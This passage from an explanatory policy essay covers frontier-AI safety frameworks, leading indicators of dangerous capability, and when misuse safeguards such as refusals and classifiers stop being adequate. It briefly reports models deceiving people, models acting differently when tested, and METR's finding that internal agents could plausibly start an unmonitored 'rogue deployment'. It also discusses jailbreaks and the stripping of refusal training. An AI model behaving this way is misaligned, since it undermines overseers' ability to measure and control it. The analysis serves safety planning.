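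*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* suggests a harsher test, in which companies behave as if they had written their commitments years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share their goals, and models have since done something close to both. But critics can invent whatever past promise suits them. A company could avoid this problem by publishing, with each revision of its commitments, what the previous version would have required for its current models and why it no longer thinks those measures are needed. Readers could then see whether it had changed its view of the danger or only of how burdensome the measures would be.

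### Scoring the written commitments

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI made the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. They scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each score. Total scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

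They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the 12.

| Area | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other responses | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies could copy established practices from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies' frameworks gave internal auditors no role, and most companies had no senior executive responsible for risk. Risk analysis had the lowest ceiling, which suggests that it needs better methods as well as more willing companies. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed in advance, so in DAPP terms they had few ways to notice that they were watching the wrong signposts.

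Stelling and colleagues found that many companies promised only to "consider" important steps such as a pause, or to take them "as appropriate". An outsider cannot predict what a company will do under such a promise, or show afterward that the company broke it. Some commitments had also weakened between versions without a clear explanation.

The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct, and a company can get credit for a commitment without showing that it would work. Someone else might weight the criteria differently, and one of the researchers had helped develop the risk management framework behind them. The comparison also predates version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic ranked first for an earlier version that included a promise to pause. A low score shows how much of a company's plan depends on decisions it has yet to make, but it does not prove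 that the company is reckless.

### What the law makes binding

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish such frameworks. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

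These laws turn some voluntary promises into duties but let companies choose many of the thresholds and safeguards. A company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easy to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have also each written a separate document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) says its version applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond the law. Regulators may therefore be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

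## What can be observed before a dangerous capability arrives?

A company can have a safeguard ready in time only if it anticipates the capability. For that it needs a leading indicator, a signpost that changes before the capability arrives. AI researchers have several, and most of them rose quickly in 2026. In the best-documented case, hacking, researchers had a few months' warning, less time than some safeguards take to build.

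### What a leading indicator must do

A leading indicator has to change before the capability arrives, and for a reason that will still hold for the next model. It should miss few real arrivals and raise few false alarms. It should also be hard to game, both for a company that wants to avoid a delay and for one that wants a high score to advertise. It has to trigger early enough for a response to be in place before the danger arrives.

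It is hard to design a test that gives early warning of a dangerous capability without raising many false alarms. An easy test gives early warning, but many of the models that pass it will be harmless. Making the test more like the dangerous act reduces false alarms, but a model that passes it may already be dangerous.

For the Afsluitdijk, Raso and colleagues could calculate the chance of each kind of error from the statistics of the sea. A dangerous AI capability arrives for the first time only once, so planners have no past arrivals to check an indicator against. They have to rely mostly on their understanding of why the indicator should change before the capability arrives.

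### Tests of easier skills

Most dangerous capabilities combine several skills. To break into a company's network, for example, an attacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it, and move from one machine to the next. Evaluators can test these skills separately. A model that lacks one of them probably can't carry out the whole attack unless a human supplies the missing skill. Passing every test is less conclusive, because the model may still fail to combine the skills.

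Tests show that AI agents can be much better at some AI research tasks than at others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs and finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

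Models are weaker still at work that requires judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who wants warning of fully automated research should therefore watch the skills that lag. An AI-designed evaluation that METR wanted to use would be much stronger evidence than another rise in coding scores.

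Skill tests also become less informative over time. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, in 2020. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s. Sarma and colleagues also cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options from the test 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions in training. Meta entered a specially tuned version of one model on a public leaderboard and released a different version. Secret and frequently replaced questions make scores harder to inflate, but a strong enough model will still reach the top of the scale.

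### Two cyber ranges in eight months

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models by having them attack simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In March 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that models had broad knowledge but limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended range.

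On December 1 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into the simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Conditions favored the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start.

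The results came about eight months apart, but the useful warning was shorter. Someone who started building new defenses when a model solved the small range would have had about five months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. A model with similar skills may have existed inside OpenAI after only three or four months, since on August 6 the company could not rule out that an unfinished version of Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections took seven months, even by the shorter estimate.

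Results on the hardest range alone gave no warning that a model would soon beat it. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and then both Astra models beat it every time. A pass-or-fail result cannot show that a model is getting closer to passing. Evaluators could get earlier warning by counting the stages of an attack that a model completes, or by adding ranges of intermediate difficulty, much as the New Zealand coastal scientists count smaller floods to anticipate larger ones.

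### Task time horizons

METR's best-known indicator does allow for gradual progress. It introduced the task-completion time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

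Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, meaning the agent has even odds of completing a task that takes a person h hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than succeeding half the time on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks of similar length, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

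METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days (6.4 months) over the whole record and about every 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023. METR added much longer tasks in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

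Even people who know this trend well have underestimated it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20 percent chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and by early March Cotra already considered the forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

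Individual time horizon estimates can be very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of the tasks and METR had few harder ones. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Understanding AI reports that METR's David Rein urged readers to believe the group when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy". In March, METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake that had inflated recent estimates. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20 percent.

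METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's treatment of human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, so part of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

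The more serious dispute is about whether the tasks represent real work. METR's main tasks are self-contained and a program can check the result, while most office work depends on context and other people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap at OpenAI had widened since June.

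This is a good reason not to use METR's time horizon as a signpost for the automation of office work. The objection is weaker for hacking, because an attacker can check immediately whether a program has worked, as METR's software does.

### Setting a trigger when growth is exponential

For sea level, planners find the trigger by subtracting the rise expected during the lead time from the tipping point. When a signpost doubles at a steady rate, they divide instead:

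trigger = tipping point ÷ 2^((lead time + test interval) ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a safeguard is adequate against models with horizons of up to 16 hours, and replacing it takes 10 months, including the test interval.

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6.9-fold | 2.3 hours |
| 4 months | 5.7-fold | 2.8 hours |
| 7 months | 2.7-fold | 5.9 hours |

If a planner sets the trigger at 5.9 hours and the horizon then doubles every four months, the horizon will reach 16 hours in 5.7 months, leaving more than four months without an adequate safeguard. By the time the replacement is ready, the horizon will be about 34 hours. If the planner instead sets the trigger at 2.8 hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, the replacement will be ready seven and a half months early.

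METR's published readings show how this rule would have worked. GPT-5, which METR added to its chart in August 2025, fell about three minutes short of the 2.3-hour trigger and further short of the 2.8-hour one. Claude Opus 4.5, added in December, passed both with a horizon of about five hours. Work on the new safeguard would therefore have begun between August and December 2025 and finished between June and October 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early reading for Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, so models had probably reached the limit by then. Even a planner who had assumed a four-month doubling time would have been one to five months late.

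If the planner found the 16-hour limit with the same tasks and testers, a systematic error in the human times inflates the limit as much as it inflates every reading, and the ratio stays the same. If someone estimated the limit another way, an error by a factor of 2.3 shifts the trigger by 1.2 doublings, or almost five months at the faster rate.

### Scaling trends

Researchers can get an earlier signal from training. Developers first pretrain a model on large amounts of text, and its pretraining loss measures how poorly it predicts that text. Loss has fallen fairly regularly as developers have used more computing power, so they can estimate the loss of a model before building it. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss trend back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross each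 limit until they can better understand and monitor their models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and has produced many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, gives figures from Kaplan's article for four OpenAI models. The capability index combines results from many benchmarks, and higher scores are better.

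| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A planner watching only the loss would have missed the whole improvement from GPT-4o to o1 and would have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. Companies could also change the loss by adjusting how they train or test a model. A limit on loss might even push them toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Since each company measures loss with its own code, outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not the values.

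OpenAI's loss has departed from its earlier trend but two capability indexes have not, so these measures currently give conflicting evidence about whether the company's progress has sped up. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, reports that METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

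Computing power and investment are easier to track from outside, and Sarma and colleagues rate both as highly robust signals of the general direction of progress. But planners can't use either to predict which capability will come next.

### AI's share of AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, other capabilities are likely to arrive sooner, so the size of that speedup is a leading indicator for many dangers. The speedup is hard to measure. The simplest method is to ask researchers how much faster they work. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed one such survey from an Anthropic risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier findings that people judge their own speedup poorly.

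METR then tried to measure the pace of progress directly. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks with internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They compared the growth of Anthropic's capability index since October 2025 with its earlier growth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

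The estimate depends on the choice of models and methods. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR's staff also relied on evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what the staff found most informative.

This indicator is also slow to show a change. METR dates the faster growth from October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later. A change in the growth rate can be detected only after several models have followed the new trend, just as the Dutch need years of readings to detect a change in the rate of sea-level rise.

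Measurements near a threshold are also open to interpretation. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

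### Where RAND's triggers stand

Sarma and colleagues set two triggers for revising assumptions of slow progress: AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own, and AI doing more than half of AI research.

On METR's well-specified tasks, the software trigger is about one doubling away. GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 50 percent reliability is about one work week. At the current rate, the best models would reach two weeks in early 2027, though they would still fail half of the projects of that length. The trigger looks much further off for ordinary research work, because OpenAI's agents were failing more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in November.

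Nobody can say with confidence whether AI does half of AI research, because the answer depends on whether they count tasks, hours or results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes the share of research done by AI as one of three public measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that handle well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

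METR's guess that AI causes about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic does not mean that AI does 80 percent of the research. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. A rough calculation can turn that into a share of the work. Suppose that AI does its part of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Then

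AI's share of the work = 1 − 1 ÷ speedup due to AI

A speedup of 1.8 gives a share of 44 percent. METR's plausible range for the total speedup is 1.3 to 3, which gives shares of 19 to 62 percent. The true share would be higher because AI's part of the work takes time. Anthropic could therefore be on either side of RAND's threshold.

Sarma and colleagues warn against using their indicators as automatic trip wires. They note that AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. But when one of their triggers is met, planners only have to revise an assumption, which does little harm if the alarm is false. One trigger is close to being met and the other may already have been, so planners have good reason to drop the assumption of slow progress now.

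### Real-world incidents

Incidents are the AI counterpart of flood damage. They persuade officials more easily than test scores do, but they usually come late. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, came only weeks before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical. Small failures can still give early warning if companies report them.

Even if capability stays the same, the number of recorded incidents rises as more people use AI and as investigators get better at recognizing AI's role. The count also misses attacks that succeed without anyone noticing. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the misuse of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on its frequency and severity are limited. Much of the evidence about AI in cyberattacks comes from the AI companies' own security teams. For a rare catastrophe such as a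 biological attack, the absence of past incidents is little reassurance, because the first incident may be the catastrophe itself.

### Sudden jumps

All these indicators depend on capabilities developing gradually enough for warning signs to appear before a dangerous capability does. A critic may object that AI systems sometimes gain abilities all at once, and the results on the hardest cyber range look like an example.

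Whether progress looks sudden depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no measure like a thermometer, where each degree is the same increase in heat. Benchmark scores, time horizons and loss space the same improvements differently, so a new model can look like a leap on one and a small step on another. A pass-or-fail test makes even steady improvement look like a jump.

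Some apparent jumps also come from looking only at released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that Anthropic's public models could suggest a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate. The unreleased models in METR's assessment make that interpretation hard to defend and suggest a lasting acceleration.

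These replies help the people who design indicators more than the people who need protection. Even if an attacker improves steadily, a company's network can go from secure to insecure between two tests. Planners can reduce this risk by testing more often and using several graded measures. But better tests alone won't be enough if planners can expect at most four months' warning and the safeguard takes ten months to build.

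### Models that outsiders have not measured

A capability may also exist inside a company before anyone outside can test it. METR usually needs one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon and does not measure every model. Its latest list of models without published horizons included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Companies can also run their models with far more computing power than most outsiders can afford, which may bring out abilities that an independent test would miss.

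Outside evaluators have begun to get access to AI companies' internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable of these at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

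This access is still voluntary, and companies can redact what the evaluators publish. More fundamentally, Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so any test, inside or outside a company, may miss a dangerous capability because the model performs differently when evaluated. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than an alarming one.

Evidence can arrive late even when reviewers have good access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, almost four months after that date. A government that had to wait for such a review would need to add the delay to its lead time. For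 the safeguard in the earlier example, with a doubling time of four months, that would lower the trigger from 2.8 hours to about 1.5.

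## When does a misuse safeguard stop being adequate?

A misuse safeguard stops being adequate when it lets through more harm than somebody has decided to tolerate. This can happen without any change to the safeguard, just as a sea wall can become too low when the sea rises. It has three separate causes: the model becomes more helpful, attackers become better equipped, or a comparable model without effective safeguards becomes available elsewhere.

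### A formula for adequacy

For one kind of serious misuse,

expected incidents a year = misuse attempts a year × chance of defeating the safeguard × chance that the model's help leads to success

The safeguard is adequate as long as the result stays within the tolerated level. The last factor should count only successes the attackers would not have had without the model.

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year, 2 percent of them defeat the safeguard, and the model's help then leads to success 0.5 percent of the time. That gives 0.1 incidents a year, or one every ten years. Suppose this is the most anyone will tolerate. If a stronger model raises the chance of success to 2 percent, the safeguard still stops 98 percent of attempts, but the expected number of incidents rises to 0.4 a year. To get back to 0.1, the company has to cut the defeat rate to 0.5 percent.

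The safeguard's tipping point follows from the same formula:

highest tolerable chance of success = tolerated level ÷ (attempts × defeat rate)

Each time the model's chance of helping someone succeed doubles, the company has to halve the defeat rate. If the company expects two doublings while it builds a better safeguard, it should start when the chance of success is a quarter of the tipping point, or 0.125 percent in this example.

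The company can't wait for incidents to show that the safeguard is inadequate. Even at 0.4 incidents a year, four times the tolerated level, there is about a 45 percent chance that two years will pass without one. It has to estimate the separate factors instead, and averages can mislead it because the people who get past a safeguard tend to be the ones who can do the most with the model's help. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 attempts come from skilled people, who have an 11 percent chance of defeating the safeguard and then a 4.1 percent chance of success. For the other 900, the chances are 1 percent and 0.1 percent. The averages across all attempts are still 2 percent and 0.5 percent, but the expected number of incidents is 0.46 a year rather than the 0.1 that the averages imply.

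### From refusals to withholding a model

The table lists the main misuse safeguards, roughly from weakest to strongest. Companies normally keep the weaker ones when they add stronger ones.

| Safeguard | Stops being adequate when | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The model's answers save a novice so much work that getting past a refusal is worth the effort | Classifiers |
| Classifiers | Dangerous requests look too much like legitimate ones | Account monitoring |
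| Account monitoring | An attacker can finish before anyone reacts | Vetted access |
| Vetted access | A single dishonest or hacked user could do intolerable harm | Withholding release |
| Weight security | The model is worth stealing to attackers the company cannot keep out | Not building or keeping the model |
| Withholding release | Use inside the company is dangerous, or others offer a similar model | Limits on development, and better defenses outside the company |

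*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines several of these safeguards. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and separate classifiers check each request and each answer. New users have to prove their identity, which makes it harder for banned users to return. The developer also reports the worst cases to the police, pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates its defenses every day.

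Refusal training is cheap, but its strength varies widely between models and tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. On the company's own broad test, Beam declined or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests. On a test of high-risk biology requests from the nonprofit SecureBio, it refused 64.6 percent, the second-best result among 13 open-weight models. Ten of the others refused 35.9 percent or less. These tests mostly use direct questions, so they are weak evidence of how well a model would resist a determined attacker. In a study of novices doing biology tasks on computers, 89.6 percent reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from AI models despite their safeguards.

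A model that refuses more often also inconveniences honest users more. Beam answered only 81.5 percent of harmless requests in the company's test. During one stage of safety training, its refusal of harmful requests improved by 8.3 percent, but its rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5 percent. A later stage reversed much of both changes.

Malicious hacking requests are especially hard for classifiers to identify, because network defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Knowing who is asking is therefore more useful than studying the request. OpenAI's early restrictions on GPT-6 Astra depended on who the user was.

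Vetting users mainly reduces the number of attempts, and a strong enough model can cancel that benefit by making each attempt more likely to succeed. If a model gave an attacker an even chance of success, a tolerated level of 0.1 incidents a year would allow only one malicious user to get through every five years. A company with thousands of approved users could hardly promise that. Weight security matters at every step, because anyone who steals the model can ignore all the company's other safeguards.

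### More helpful models

Researchers measure a model's helpfulness with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Early results were reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement, possibly due to chance, in their answers about creating biological threats. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams made with and without AI.

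Newer models know much more. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading AI models with no safety classifiers. Of those 77, 4 completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without AI.

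The models may still have helped, since the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI adds about 40 percent to the novice's original chance of success at the central estimate and about 160 percent at the upper end, where the company would need a defeat rate only a quarter as high as at the central estimate. Even the largest trial of its kind therefore leaves it very uncertain how strong a safeguard must be.

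AI helps novices much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, so people could get more help from the same models by learning to use them well. A safeguard could then pass its tipping point without the release of a new model.

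The most elaborate study of attack planning came from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper. One group planned with an unreleased model, another planned without it, and a third planned without it and then used it to improve their plans. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

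The experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level in all four areas, but only the radiological plans met the study's standard for a material improvement. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and no area was above the threshold in repeat tests. This is a useful example of a trigger leading to action before release, although Amazon set the threshold, paid for the work and judged the outcome. The results also rest on expert judgment of written plans.

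Reflection AI ran a much smaller trial before releasing Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The average scores were 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one Kimi user earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion because it had no group working without AI. It can at most suggest that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi.

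Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months and developing safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

### Better-equipped attackers

A company decides when to release a more helpful model, so it can test its safeguards first, but attackers may find or buy a new jailbreak at any time. If a jailbreak spreads and raises the defeat rate in the earlier example from 2 percent to 20 percent, expected incidents rise tenfold, even though the model hasn't changed.

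A company can use a safety case to argue that it has prepared for this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published by Google DeepMind in 2025, describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm. When that argument is no longer convincing, the developer needs a control case, which depends on safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies reached this point with biology in 2025.

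Clymer and colleagues wrote a detailed example of a control case. They measure a safeguard's strength by how long it delays an attacker, which is more informative than the share of requests it blocks. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a paid red team tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how much time each person spends evading the safeguards, and adds time for the accounts they would have lost to bans. It then calculates

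expected harm a year = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t will succeed, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying. The developer calculates this for a world with the protected model and for one without it, and the difference is the risk the model adds.

For example, suppose an attacker needs answers to 100 harmful requests and can use five answers a day. Getting through them all would take 20 days with an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds 0.4 days per request, the total rises to 60 days. If half of all attackers would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 60, the safeguards stop four-fifths of those who would otherwise get all the answers.

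Now suppose a stronger model can give the same help in 25 answers. Even with the safeguards, the attacker needs only 15 days, and more than half of all attackers will persist that long. Getting each request past the safeguards is as hard as before, but they no longer delay attackers enough.

The safety case also covers what happens after release. The red team keeps looking for weaknesses, and the developer promises to fix a dangerous one, or restrict access, within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that appeared suddenly and worked on every request. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the tolerated level because an attacker still needed time to do the work, which leaves two months to spare. A month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only days, and they leave that case unsolved.

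They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Experts have to guess how many people will try and how long they will persist, and the red team has to be at least as capable as the real attackers. The example also assumes that the AI model can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route. A later model might give dangerous help to experts, and the red team's results would not show it. Each claim in a safety case therefore needs its own signpost, as the assumptions do in Dewar's planning method.

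### Comparable open-weight models

Attackers can also avoid a company's safeguards by using someone else's model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor or ban users, and people can often remove the model's refusal training. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of recent open-weight models. CAISI, a US government center that tests AI, found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

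Open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by around five to seven months, according to the latest estimates. In July 2026, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated six to seven months, using an index of cyber tests from the research group Epoch AI. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5.

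The gap depends on what researchers measure. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across many kinds of task. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, so the longer estimate could be more accurate. None of these figures measures dangerous help with biology.

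Open-weight models change the calculation. In the earlier example, the closed model gives attackers a 2 percent chance of success and has a safeguard that 2 percent of them defeat. If the other 98 percent turn to a weaker open-weight model with no effective safeguards, they might have a 0.5 percent chance of success.

| Situation | Incidents through the closed model | Incidents through the open model | Total a year |
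|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable open model | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Weaker open model available | 0.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Same, with a perfect safeguard on the closed model | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Open model catches up | 0.4 | 19.6 | 20 |

With the weaker open model available, even a perfect safeguard on the closed model would prevent only 0.3 incidents a year. After the open model catches up, the safeguard would prevent none, because everyone it stopped would have the same chance of success with the open model. Its main benefit would then be the delay it provided before the open model caught up. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a preparation period in which defenders can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems.

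Software companies could use those months to find flaws and get fixes to their users. Better defenses of this kind reduce either the chance that an attack succeeds or the damage it does, whichever model the attacker uses. But the fixes are now also a source of risk. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

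Open-weight models can already provide much of the biological knowledge that closed models refuse to share. On SecureBio's test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the reference score is 31 percent, above the median expert's score. All 13 open-weight models in Reflection AI's comparison scored at least 48 percent, and Beam scored highest, at 61 percent. The laboratory trial is a reason not to equate these scores with the ability to make a weapon, but a closed model that refuses to answer such questions is no longer withholding scarce information.

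Reflection AI justified publishing Beam by pointing to the availability of similar models. It rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model does not materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. The reasoning is sound for a single release, since attackers gain little from one more model of the same strength. But each release also raises the standard of comparison for the next. If every developer may publish a model that is 10 percent more helpful to attackers than the best one available, eight such releases will more than double that help. Under this rule a safeguard never reaches a tipping point, because the level of risk considered acceptable rises along with the actual risk.

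### Who sets the tolerated level?

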